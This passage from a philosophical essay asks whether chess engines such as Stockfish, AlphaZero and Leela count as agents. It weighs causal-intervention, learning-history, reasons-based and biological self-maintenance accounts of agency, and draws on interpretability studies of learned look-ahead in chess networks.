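"Discovering Agents" illustrates the test with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If an experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, going left becomes the better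 choice, with a 0.7 probability of getting the cheese. A mouse that wants the cheese will start going left after enough trials to discover the change.

The test can also distinguish a goal from a means to it. The mouse adapts when the ice changes as well as when the cheese moves. But if its position no longer affected whether it got any cheese, it would stop adapting to the ice, so reaching a particular square was only a means. We could use the same test to check whether a chess engine has the goal of capturing the opponent's queen, as Dung suggested. We would make queen captures irrelevant to the result, give the engine a chance to adapt, and then change how the queen moves. If the engine still adjusted its play to capture queens, capturing them would be a goal in its own right.

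Kenton and colleagues don't test a chess program either, but we can apply their definition to one by changing the rules so that queens no longer move diagonally. A human player would adapt as soon as someone explained the change, but the imitation network would keep rating moves as if queens could still move diagonally until someone produced new estimates under the new rules and retrained it.

A minimax program adapts without retraining if we give it the new rules. In the earlier example, White's first move was worth 0 and the second −2, because Black had a strong reply to the second. If that reply was a diagonal queen move, it is now illegal. Only the reply worth +3 remains, so the program switches to the second move. AlphaZero would adapt only partly. With the new rules in its search, it would find some of the consequences at once, but its network would still judge positions by what it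 had learned about the old queen until a new round of self-play corrected it.

The planner that Butlin excludes therefore does fairly well on this test, but the result depends on whether giving a program new rules counts as informing it of a change or as building a different program. Kenton and colleagues require that the system can become aware of the change, which is easy to understand for a person but may have no clear meaning for a program whose rules are part of its code.

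The two accounts also disagree about engines that no longer learn. Kenton and colleagues consider a thermostat whose heater starts cooling the room. The thermostat won't adapt, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with its creation process* as an agent. Similarly, they treat a reinforcement learning process as an agent but say that the frozen policy it produces generally isn't one. Butlin holds that a frozen system is still an agent, because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning. He considers defining agents by their capacity to learn, which would count an untrained network as an agent but not a fully trained, frozen one. He rejects this definition because he thinks whether an output is an action depends on how it came about.

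Butlin's answer seems better for AlphaZero playing ordinary chess, because ending the training doesn't change how it chooses its moves. The frozen engine looks less like an agent when the rules change and it keeps playing for wins that are no longer possible. Including the creation process only partly solves this problem. When that process consists of human designers, as with the thermostat, the whole system unsurprisingly adapts, and most of the credit belongs to the designers. AlphaZero's training, however, could adapt to a new queen without anyone working out how to use the piece.

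In an Alignment Forum post that develops the same approach, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree, so we can ask how quickly a system adapts, how well, and to which changes. For example, a person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may evolve warmer fur. They also treat agency as relative to the variables in the model. In their example, Mr Jones waters his lawn because it makes the grass green. If his sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, though he may still be able to walk around the garden.

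Lookup tables can also be a problem for the causal test. The table of good chess moves fails the test because its entries stay the same when the rules for the queen change. But we can imagine a much larger table that lists a good move for every position under every set of rules. This table would pass, because its moves would change as soon as it received the new rules. Anyone who still thinks it has no goal has to appeal to its inner workings or its history.

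### Why history should matter

Butlin appeals to history mainly because agents can succeed or fail, and something has to set the standard for success. He draws on a widely held theory of function in biology. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but their function is to pump, because pumping is why natural selection preserved hearts. Learning also preserves whatever had the right effects, so it too can create standards. Butlin distinguishes the functions of parts from the goals of whole systems. A group of parameters in AlphaZero might have the function of detecting a weak king, but the goal of winning belongs to the whole system, because that is what plays the game from beginning to end.

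Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, gives a different argument, based on control. He argues that an agent must own the mechanism that produces its behaviour, and that it comes to do so by learning. He applies this to people too, saying that they are not agents at birth. As an artificial system learns, we can watch its designers gradually hand over control. This offers a reply to the sceptic in *Machine Intentions*, who asks how an artefact could act of its own accord when its design completely determines its purpose. DeepMind decided that AlphaZero should win, but not which sacrifices it should make. However, a minimax program also makes moves that its designers neither chose nor foresaw, so learning may not be the only way for designers to give up control.

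Dennett asked Dretske why the link between an internal state and behaviour has to come from learning, when evolution or design could produce the same link. Butlin says the simple answer is that plants and thermostats would otherwise count as agents, but he finds it unsatisfying. He suggests that agents may need some independence from their designers' knowledge, then grants Dretske the learning requirement to concentrate on other matters. The requirement therefore has little support beyond our reluctance to count thermostats as agents.

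Evolution is the harder part of Dennett's question. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest without having learned to, and this benefits it only later, when it has no competitors for food. Natural selection preserved the behaviour because of that later benefit, which looks much like sensitivity to instrumental value. Butlin's introduction says that having a goal requires a history of learning or selection of a particular kind, but his formal definition mentions only learning. The chick might therefore have a goal according to the introduction, but not according to the definition.

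We could define agency without appealing to a system's history by requiring some reasoning at the moment of action. Butlin replies that this requirement would not distinguish AlexNet from DeepMind's Atari player, since neither does much reasoning before it produces an output. His reply works only if we already agree that the Atari player is an agent.

### Swampman

The best-known objection to all history-based accounts is a thought experiment in which lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of the philosopher Donald Davidson. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* points out that this creature has neither ancestors nor a learning history, so neither evolution nor learning can give him goals. He would walk, talk and play chess exactly as Davidson would, but if goals require a history, he has no goals. *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, which discusses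 the parallel problem for theories of meaning, reports an informal survey in which this case was the main reason the author's colleagues did not accept a history-based theory.

Butlin accepts that Swampman would not immediately be an agent. He also thinks systems become agents gradually as learning comes to explain more of what they do, so Swampman could presumably become one before long. On the causal test, Swampman would be an agent from the start, because he would change his play as soon as someone told him about the new queen.

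On Butlin's account, an ordinary copy of AlphaZero has the goal of winning because its parameters result from the original's training. But suppose that, by an improbable coincidence, a disk fault wrote exactly the same file on another computer. The two programs would run the same search and win the same games, but on Butlin's account only the ordinary copy would have the goal of winning.

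## Acting for reasons

If you ask a chess player why she gave up her knight, she will probably mention something about the position, such as that her opponent's king had no safe square. Many philosophers think her move was an action because she made it for a reason of this kind. For them, how she learned the game matters less than what led her to make this move.

### Doing something on purpose

The standard conception of action, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it, takes intentional action as the basic notion and ties it closely to acting for a reason. The encyclopedia traces this conception to Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) and Donald Davidson's papers from 1963 onwards. In their early work, Anscombe and Davidson treated acting intentionally and acting for a reason as the same thing.

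The conception also has to cover things we do unintentionally. In Davidson's example, you flip a switch to turn on the light and, without knowing it, alert a burglar. Davidson counts this as one event with several descriptions. The event is intentional under "turning on the light" but not under "alerting the burglar", and because it is the same event, alerting the burglar is still something you did. Similarly, a chess player who moves her bishop to attack a rook may unintentionally leave her queen undefended, and that is still something she did. On this view, a being that never did anything intentionally would never act.

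Anscombe picked out intentional actions by a special sense of the question "Why?", which asks for a reason. A chess player who knocks over her king to resign can give such a reason, so she acted intentionally, whereas a player whose sleeve caught the king can give only a cause. Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, describes Anscombe's book as an account of what it is to do something on purpose. Philosophers who follow Anscombe hold that an agent's knowledge of what she is doing helps make the action intentional, which is a hard condition for any chess engine to meet.

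Anscombe and Davidson both took the structure of a reason from Aristotle's practical syllogism. The major premise corresponds to the agent's goal, and the minor premise to the agent's belief about how to reach it. For example, Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one from Gus. Davidson called such a pair of desire and belief a primary reason.

### Reasons as causes

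In a version of the example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, Larry goes to Gus's for a haircut. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus sells it, but that isn't why he goes. Either desire, with its matching belief, would justify the trip, so something else must distinguish the reason he acted on from the other reason he had. Davidson answered that only the desire for a haircut, with its matching belief, caused him to go.

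Some philosophers had argued that reasons could not be causes. A. I. Melden argued that a driver doesn't count as intentionally signalling a turn unless he wants to signal one, so the desire and the action are logically connected, whereas a cause should be independent of its effect. Davidson replied that the connection lies only in how we describe the events. For example, we define sunburn as a burn from the sun, but the sun still causes it.

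This led to the standard theory of action, according to which a movement is an intentional action, done for a reason, if the right mental states cause it in the right way. Later versions add an intention to the belief and desire, because someone can want clean teeth and believe she needs a dentist for that, yet not set off until she intends to go.

The words "in the right way" are there to exclude cases like Davidson's climber. He is holding another man on a rope, wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and realises that he could do this by loosening his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen. His desire and belief cause the movement they would justify, but he doesn't let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

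The same thing could happen to a chess program. Suppose an engine's search selects a rook move, but the long calculation overheats a chip, and the fault makes the program output a random move that happens to be the same. The search caused the output, and the output matched the search's result, but that result is not why the engine played the move.

One proposed repair requires an intention to be the immediate cause of the movement, with no attack of nerves in between. Another requires the movement to be sensitive to changes in the circumstances. Both earlier cases fail this requirement, since the climber's hands would have opened in the same way if the rope had been stickier, and the faulty chip would have printed the same move if the search had preferred another. This second repair works well for the engine, but it doesn't cover another of Davidson's examples, in which a man shoots at his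 enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim. The shot was intentional and had the desired result, and the problem arose after it. Some defenders of the theory therefore also require events to follow roughly the agent's plan.

Other philosophers reject the causal theory and explain actions by their purposes. They can still distinguish Larry's two reasons by asking what he would have done if Gus had sold no cream soda, or had given no haircuts. With a chess engine, we can answer such questions by restoring the position, changing one thing and running the program again.

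### A search beside a syllogism

In the earlier example of a minimax search, White's first option could be a knight move and the second a pawn push. A human player might reach the same decision as the engine by reasoning in words.

| Step | The player's reasoning | The engine's calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | I want the best position I can get | Higher scores are better for White |
| Consequences | After the pawn push, one reply wins two pawns for Black and another loses three | The pawn push leads to −2 or +3, the knight move to 0 or +1 |
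| The opponent | Black will choose the reply that is worst for me | The pawn push is worth −2, the knight move 0 |
| Choice | So I'll move the knight | 0 is higher than −2, so output the knight move |

*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research on humans and machines, credits Claude Shannon with dividing the choice of a move into searching the game tree and evaluating positions. Evaluation plays the role of a syllogism's major premise, since it determines which outcomes are worth having, and search plays the role of the minor premise, since it determines which moves lead to them. The engine also compares options with one another, which a simple syllogism doesn't do.

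The engine isn't missing a step, but its goal doesn't seem to be a premise in the way the player's is. She can weigh winning against other things, and might accept a draw because it would secure first prize. The engine takes the highest score because its programmers wrote it to, and nothing in the program represents a high score as worth having. This difference matters, but we shouldn't demand that every part of reasoning be a premise. If the player had to add the premise "I should do what my reasoning favours", she would need another premise to act on that one, and so on, and she would never move. At some point a person's thinking, like the engine's, must lead to action without a further premise.

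It is also unclear whether the engine's states mean anything to it. Its programmers know that −2 stands for the loss of two pawns, but the program would run the same way if nobody knew this.

### Facts in favour of a move

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that reinforcement learning systems act for reasons if they search forward through a model of their environment. As Dung sets out the argument, such a system represents the situations its actions will lead to and how valuable they are, and chooses an action by combining the two. It therefore represents facts that count in favour of its actions, given its goals, and acts on those facts. In chess, the fact that a sacrifice exposes the enemy king counts in favour of the sacrifice if you are trying to win. MuZero, which learned its own model of the game, could base a move on something close to that fact.

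This argument is easier to accept if reasons are facts rather than mental states, as Alvarez (2016) holds in *Reasons for action, acting for reasons, and rationality*. The king is exposed whether or not MuZero has a mind. But a system such as a lookup table can act in line with a fact without acting on it, so Butlin's argument also requires that the system represent the fact.

*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) holds that a system must be able to model the outcomes of possible actions to be an agent at all, not just to act for reasons. By contrast, *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) allows that systems can have intent without planning or searching ahead.

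Dung replies that Butlin has described only what psychologists call goal-directed control, in which a system represents outcomes and their values separately and works out which action is best. In habitual control, by contrast, the system has learned that a certain move is good in a certain situation but doesn't represent what the move will bring about. Dung agrees that goal-directed control is a more demanding way of having goals, but thinks acting for reasons requires two further things.

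First, the system must have beliefs. Dung borrows an account of belief from the philosophers Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak. The system's information must be separate enough from its motivation that the system can combine the same information with different goals. The information must have some structure, typically by representing objects and their properties, and the system must be able to revise it given new evidence. A minimax program meets part of this condition, because it could use the same representation of the board if we reversed the scores and made it try to lose. The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained meets less of it, since it outputs only a chance of winning. Dung thinks some current or near-future systems that learn a model might have beliefs in this sense.

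Second, the beliefs must be reasons *for the system*. Dung suggests that this may require it to represent its reasons as reasons, reflect on them, and approve or reject them. A player can notice that she is about to sacrifice her knight mainly because it would look brilliant, and decide that this is a bad reason. An engine may change its move after searching more deeply, but it doesn't evaluate whether material is the right thing to pursue. Dung treats beliefs and reflection as jointly sufficient for acting for reasons, and leaves open whether a system could have reasons of its own in some simpler way.

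Dung's main argument for ownership is that without it, too much would count as intentional. When you reach for a rook, your brain calculates how to move your arm, using representations that you can't inspect or reflect on. Those representations aren't your reasons. This argument is convincing for people, but it doesn't fully apply to a chess engine. We can say the motor calculations aren't your reasons because you also have thoughts about the rook, which are. An engine has no further level of thought from which its search results are excluded. We could conclude either that it owns no reasons or that the results belong to the engine as a whole, and the arm example doesn't settle which is right.

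### Looking ahead without a search program

We know that MuZero looks ahead because its designers gave it a search procedure. An imitation network has no such procedure, but it might have learned to do something similar internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether one of Leela's networks does this when run without search. The network was trained, with supervised learning, on the search results of an earlier Leela model, so it is an imitation network and would not be an agent on Butlin's account of learning.

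The team started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess and kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate with a rook on h4. If the network looks ahead, it should use information about the rook on h4 when choosing the knight move.

The network keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so the team could alter one square's numbers at a time. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version that changed its preferred move, then copied the numbers for a single square from the altered run into the original one. Doing this in a middle layer, for the square where the third move would land, reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50 to 13 per cent. The largest effect from any other square,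 excluding the altered square and the target of the first move, averaged 0.55.

Another component of the network often carried information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. Setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe that read the network's internal numbers predicted the target square of the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on a network with random parameters.

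This was good evidence that the network used information about a later move to choose an earlier one. But it covered only difficult puzzles and a single line of play, so it didn't show that the network compared alternatives.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both sides' moves, though the signs were weaker for more distant moves. Cruz also studied 609 positions that each had two about equally good lines. Interfering with the third move of one line often made the network more likely to start the other, as we would expect if it weighed both. Cruz concedes that these methods can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

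*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows the comparison between moves more clearly. It traces which internal features of a newer Leela network contributed to its two most probable moves, and finds that the two sets overlapped by only about 7 per cent. In one position, White could give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8 per cent and a pawn capture 35.8 per cent. When the team changed a feature so that the network treated the target square as defended by Black's rook, the probability of the queen move fell to 9.3 per cent. This is how a minor premise should work, since a queen that Black can capture does not give checkmate. But removing one of White's own pawns, which had nothing to do with the checkmate, raised the probability of the queen move to 91.7 per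 cent.

Leela's network sometimes finds the right move in an intermediate layer and then plays another. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not. The network still showed signs of look-ahead in these puzzles. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3 per cent of the puzzles the network played a quiet move instead. When the team adjusted a late layer to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles.

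These cases bear on Davidson's point about Larry. The network contained information that favoured the sacrifice, but a general leaning towards safety determined the move. The results don't show that the network was like a person who knows what she should do and does something else. It rated the position after the correct move more highly in 97 per cent of the puzzles, but only when the team ran it separately on the later positions, so it may not have already rated the sacrifice higher when it chose the quiet move.

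### What the engine's states mean to it

A probe can find information that a network never uses, and such information would be meaningful only to the researcher. Cruz's probes, for example, found information about the opponent's replies, but interfering with the squares of those replies had no clear direct effect. Changing the information about the third move, however, changes what the network plays.

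A feature may be useful inside the system and still not represent anything. Representations can be wrong, so there must be a standard for when they are right. The learning history that Butlin uses to explain goals could also provide this standard. If training preserved a feature because it tracked which squares the enemy rook defends, the feature is mistaken when it is active for an undefended square. On this approach, the team that altered Leela's network gave it a false representation. Deep Blue's patterns were made by hand, so their standard would have to come from the engineers.

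According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anscombe and Davidson also emphasised that an agent must be able to use its representations as premises in practical reasoning. Leela's network combines information about a bishop, a rook and a king to choose a move, but it can't use the same information for anything else, such as advising a beginner or deciding to offer a draw.

Davidson would have denied that it had any beliefs, because he thought that only creatures with a language could have them. Adina Roskies's paper *Davidson on Believers* sets out one version of his argument, in a section headed *Davidson's Master Argument*, and rejects its conclusion. This version depends on the concept of objective truth. To believe something, you must understand that it could be false, and Davidson held that this understanding requires language. Roskies considers several things that Davidson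 might mean by having a concept of belief, and uses research on children and animals to argue that the argument fails on each of them. It seems to work only if the meaning changes partway through.

If Davidson is right, neither Stockfish nor a dog has reasons. A language model is a less obvious case, since it can produce a sentence explaining its chess move. But by language Davidson meant the ability to express one's thoughts and understand those of others, so producing sentences would not settle whether the model has reasons. Like Larry's cream soda, the explanation might also be a good reason for the move that had nothing to do with why the model made it.

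### Frankfurt's spider

Harry Frankfurt thought that an account of action shouldn't start with reasons. In *The Problem of Action* (1978), he argued that the difference between what an agent does and what merely happens to it also applies to spiders. A spider walking across a table controls its legs, and the movements have a purpose for it. If a gust of wind blows the spider across the table, its legs may move too, but it isn't walking. Frankfurt held that the same contrast exists in people, so we can't explain it by abilities that spiders lack.

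He proposed that an action is purposive movement that the agent guides while it is happening. This also gives a simple account of the climber, who didn't act because he wasn't guiding his hands when they loosened. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) finds problems in recent theories that develop this idea and recommends returning to Anscombe. *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* asks whether we can be sure that spiders have no intentions, and cites research on their cognition. If they do have intentions, the standard theory could cover them, but only if it dropped Davidson's language requirement.

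A chess engine outputs a move rather than guiding a movement as the spider does. Over a whole game it behaves more like the spider, changing course whenever the opponent spoils its plan. But Frankfurt requires the creature itself to do the guiding, so Dung's question about whether reasons are the engine's own applies to guidance too. The spider still shows that an engine could be an agent without having reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows for this by suggesting that the standard theory may describe only one kind of agency, the intentional kind.

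### Reasons and the environment

The standard theory defines intentional action by mental states, a movement and the causal connection between them, and doesn't mention the environment. Some additions to the theory do involve the environment. For example, if a movement must be sensitive to changes in the circumstances, the circumstances must be able to change. Davidson also argued in 1992 that our thoughts have definite objects only because we interact with another being, so having such thoughts would require another being as well as an environment.

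None of this requires an open-ended environment. A chess opponent changes the circumstances with every move, even though the rules fix all the possibilities in advance. When the player gives up her knight because the enemy king cannot reach safety, her reason concerns only the pieces on the board.

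## Autonomy: running unaided and keeping oneself in being

Once you have set the clock and started a game, Stockfish plays without further help, taking in each new position, searching and outputting a move until the game is over. Engineers would call this autonomy, but many biologists and philosophers of biology think that an autonomous system must keep itself in existence, and that only such a system can act.

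### Two meanings of one word

Operational autonomy means running without step-by-step outside intervention. It comes in degrees, and chess engines have plenty of it. Engineers use the word "autonomy" loosely, and Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo point out that its broadest sense covers even remote-controlled robots. Tomczyk (2024) complains in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that researchers who define autonomy as independence seldom explain what kind they mean.

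In the biological sense, autonomy involves self-maintenance, which means that a system continually produces and repairs the organisation its existence depends on. The chemical reactions in a bacterium, for example, build its membrane, and the membrane keeps the reactions together so that they can continue. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, reserve the word "autonomous" for systems that define their own identity and norms, and call a machine that merely runs unaided "automatic".

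The operational and biological meanings of autonomy are easy to confuse. Stockfish is operationally autonomous because it plays without human help, but that doesn't show that it has its own norms, which come with biological autonomy. The reverse mistake is to conclude that a person must be choosing Stockfish's moves because it doesn't maintain itself.

The engineering paper *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) comes close to the first version. Under the heading "Staying Alive", it lists fuel, maintenance and the cooperation of others among an agent's needs, and says the agent must take care of itself to guarantee its autonomy. In one example, a factory robot with faulty sensors delivers packages to the wrong places, and other machines and the human supervisors may stop trusting it. The robot needs fuel and trust to do its job, but unlike an animal that has starved to death, a robot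 that has run out of fuel works again as soon as someone refills its tank.

### Individuals that mark themselves off

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde give the most exact version of the biological view in *Defining Agency* (2009). They start from a description they hope nobody will dispute, in which an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a specific environment. They draw three conditions from it. The system must define its own individuality, be the active source of its interaction with the environment, and regulate that interaction by its own norms. They hold that each condition is necessary and the three together are sufficient.

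The first condition looks trivial because we can distinguish anything from its surroundings. A table, a pen and a lamp make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. The parts of a clock are fixed together, but what belongs to the clock *as a clock* still depends on people who want to know the time. Barandiaran and colleagues think that robots usually count as individuals only in one of these two ways.

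They argue that not every agent can owe its identity to an observer who distinguishes it from its surroundings. The observer is an agent too, so a second observer would have to pick out the first, a third the second, and so on without end. At least some agents must therefore distinguish themselves from their surroundings. The philosopher Hans Jonas had drawn the same contrast in 1968, writing that we grant an artefact its identity, whereas a living thing owns its identity.

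This regress argument shows that not every agent can have a borrowed identity, which is not enough to establish the condition. The chain could stop at a human being, who marks herself off and then picks out a chess engine. To exclude the engine, we would also have to assume that nothing with a borrowed identity can act. The argument gives no reason to assume this, so support for the condition has to come from what organisms do to mark themselves off.

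A cell constantly replaces its molecules, but the network of reactions that makes them lasts. Barandiaran and colleagues generalise from this that a set of processes forms an individual if each process depends on at least one other in the set, supports at least one other, and would run down if isolated from the rest. By this definition, the sugar supply a cell depends on is not part of the cell, because the supply doesn't depend on the cell.

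Self-maintenance alone isn't enough. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, compares a rock, which stays as it is if left alone, with a tornado, which lasts only while energy flows through it. The tornado's whirling helps hold it together, but it can do nothing to keep going when the weather changes. A cell also needs a constant flow of matter and energy, but it can control some of the conditions it depends on.

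### The diver and the gliding bird

The second condition, which Barandiaran and colleagues call interactional asymmetry, distinguishes doing something from undergoing it. They reject two simple tests for this. The first is whether the agent supplies the energy for its actions, which fails because when a bird glides towards a target, the wind supplies most of the energy and the bird only adjusts its wings slightly. The second is whether there are statistical signs that changes in the agent come before changes in its surroundings, which has trouble telling someone who dives off a cliff from someone who falls off it. Both move in almost the same way, mostly under gravity and air, and the difference may last only a split second.

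Their own proposal is that an agent changes the terms on which it and its environment affect each other. They express it in three equations:

d*S*/d*t* = *F*<sub>Q</sub>(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*<sub>Q</sub>(*S*, *E*)

Δ*p* = *H*<sub>T</sub>(*S*), where *p* is part of *Q*.

*S* is the agent's state and *E* the environment's. In the first two equations, changes in the agent and changes in the environment each depend on both states, so neither has a special role yet. *Q* stands for the conditions under which they affect each other, such as whether there is solid ground beneath the diver's feet. The third equation breaks the symmetry because, for a certain time *T*, the agent's own state changes some of those conditions, *p*.

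The diver's muscles change *S*, so the ground no longer holds her up. Gravity pulls her down, but she started the fall. Her action also depends on conditions she doesn't control, since the same movement in the middle of a field would only make her hop forwards. The equation applies only for a time because an agent doesn't have to be active constantly. The bird can drift for long stretches between adjustments and still be gliding.

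Barandiaran and colleagues admit that a modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a change in the conditions or as an ordinary change of state. The same problem arises in chess. When White moves a rook, the position changes, which seems like a change in the state *E*, but so does the set of legal moves open to Black, which seems like a change in the conditions *p*.

### The tremor, the kitten and the bacterium

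A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual, and her tremor comes from her own body, but the tremor isn't an action. Barandiaran and colleagues explain this by their third condition, normativity. A norm is a standard by which what a system does counts as success or failure, and the tremor isn't directed at meeting any norm of hers. Planets have no norms, since they can't fail to follow the law of gravity. The norm must also belong to the system, so an observer's opinion that the system is doing well or badly is not enough.

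When a mother cat warms her kitten, the warmth is good for the kitten by a standard that its own body sets, because the kitten will die if it gets too cold. But the mother moves the kitten closer to her, so the kitten is not the agent of the warming.

A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three conditions. It produces and repairs itself. It propels itself with flagella (whip-like threads) and changes how they rotate as the concentration of sugar changes. Sugar is good for it because its metabolism needs sugar, and a poison is bad for it because the poison damages the membrane or the reactions inside. Nobody had to decide this for the bacterium. Jonas put the idea most generally when he wrote of metabolism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal". Unlike a rock, an organism has to keep doing things to continue existing.

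### Adding a chess engine

Barandiaran and colleagues compare such cases in a table that doesn't include a chess engine. The first five rows below follow their verdicts, and the last applies their conditions to an engine in the middle of a game.

| Case | Does it define its own individuality? | Is it the active source? | Does the interaction follow its own norms? | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
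| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chess engine during a game | No | Yes, on a loose reading | No | No |

The first "no" for the engine needs some defence, because a running engine does contain a loop. The search uses the evaluation to score positions, and the scores direct the rest of the search, so each depends on the other. But when this loop stops, the program stays on the disk unchanged, rather like the rock, and someone can start it again next year. A cell, by contrast, falls apart if its reactions stop for long. The engine's processes also don't make one another. Stockfish's search, for example, doesn't write the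 evaluation code or repair the memory chips.

The case for calling the engine the active source is stronger. Its calculation determines which move it plays, and the move limits what the opponent can do. Relying on outside electricity doesn't rule the engine out, since the wind that carries the bird also comes from outside. The engine waits for its turn, but an agent doesn't have to be active all the time. If a tremor gets a "yes" in this column, a chess engine should too. On a stricter reading the engine gets a "no", because Barandiaran and colleagues treat individuality as a precondition for the other two conditions. Their full definition also requires the system's influence on the interaction to help maintain the system, which an ordinary chess move doesn't do.

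In the last column of conditions, the engine's standard of success comes from the rules of chess and from engineers who wanted it to win. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a system which only optimises an externally fixed function is not a model of agency, and that is a fair description of AlphaZero's training. AlphaZero is still the hardest engine to exclude here, because losing a training game changes the parameters it uses in later games. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which otherwise takes norms to arise from self-maintenance, grants that reinforcement learning captures an important aspect of normativity, since evaluation is part of the system's continuing interaction and learning. But these changes only affect how well AlphaZero plays, and a version that lost every game would not wear out any sooner.

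A human player didn't invent the rules of chess either. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for norms that come from society, as long as the individual adopts them and succeeding or failing affects her, for instance her social identity. Barandiaran and Almendros develop this idea by describing a person as a network of habits that sustain one another. A philosopher who struggles to write a sentence correctly is also, in a small way, continuing to be a philosopher. Similarly, losing a tournament game can threaten a person's identity if she thinks of herself as a chess player.

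### Do needs create norms?

The step from needing something to having a norm is the weakest part of the view. A candle flame needs oxygen, but nobody thinks it *ought* to get oxygen or has made a mistake if it goes out. It also seems to be just a fact that a bacterium dies without sugar. To turn this fact into a norm, we apparently have to add that the bacterium's survival is good, and it isn't clear what would make it good.

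One reply is that the bacterium can act to improve its situation. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) makes this point with a distinction from the philosopher Mark Bickhard. A flame keeps itself burning, but it can't change its behaviour to find better conditions. A bacterium can switch from one process to another when conditions change, for example by tumbling and setting off in a new direction. Some of these switches work and others don't, so at least something can go wrong. Barandiaran and Moreno argue in *Adaptivity* that a basic metabolism may explain where norms come from, but that adapting to changes also takes a subsystem that regulates that metabolism.

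A thermostat also corrects deviations and sometimes fails, so correction alone doesn't give a system norms of its own. But the thermostat will be fine however cold the room gets, while the bacterium's existence depends on its corrections. This explains well why the standard is the bacterium's own, since its needs follow from how it works, whereas someone chose the thermostat's temperature. It explains less convincingly why there is a standard at all. A sceptic can still say that the bacterium has conditions of survival and some mechanisms that usually meet them, and that "success" is our word for the cases where they do.

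The same sceptic would also have to reject the history-based standards Butlin uses, since natural selection and learning are also just things that happened. One clear advantage of the self-maintenance view over those accounts is that it depends on how a system is organised now, so Swampman, the duplicate of Davidson created by a chance lightning strike, would have needs and norms as soon as he existed. The two approaches also disagree about ordinary cases. Barandiaran and colleagues count a plant that has learned nothing as an agent, but Dretske does not. They would exclude AlphaZero, which is plausibly an agent on Butlin's account.

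People sometimes act against their own survival, which is awkward for the view that an agent's basic goal is to exist. A hunger striker, for example, refuses food knowing what will happen. Barandiaran and colleagues can reply that habits and ways of life also sustain themselves and can have their own norms, so the striker may be preserving a political identity at the expense of her body. But this makes it rather easy for something to have a norm. A smoking habit also sustains itself, because each cigarette strengthens the craving for another. If the habit has its own norm, lighting up meets that norm even when the smoker is trying to quit. The account needs some way to decide which norms are the person's own, and the fact that a pattern sustains itself doesn't settle this.

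*A Matter of Time* (2026) argues that persistence and a tendency to return to a stable state are not enough to make something an agent, and it includes the 2009 paper among the theories it criticises. The objection is strong against theories that would count thermostats and tornadoes as agents, but weaker against the 2009 definition, which requires a network of processes that would each run down without the others and a system that regulates its interactions with the environment.

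### Must an agent be alive?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Barandiaran and colleagues require metabolic self-maintenance, and concludes that artificial systems are not capable of even minimal agency. As support, it cites their remark that being specific about the requirements shows how much the development of artificial agents still needs. But the remark doesn't imply that developing them is impossible. The 2009 paper also states that its definition is not restricted to living organisms, though it treats being alive as sufficient for agency, at least when an organism has to regulate its interactions. The processes that sustain one another could be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity, loops of sensing and moving, or social habits. The encyclopedia's conclusion is therefore right about existing chess engines, but too strong as a claim about every possible machine.

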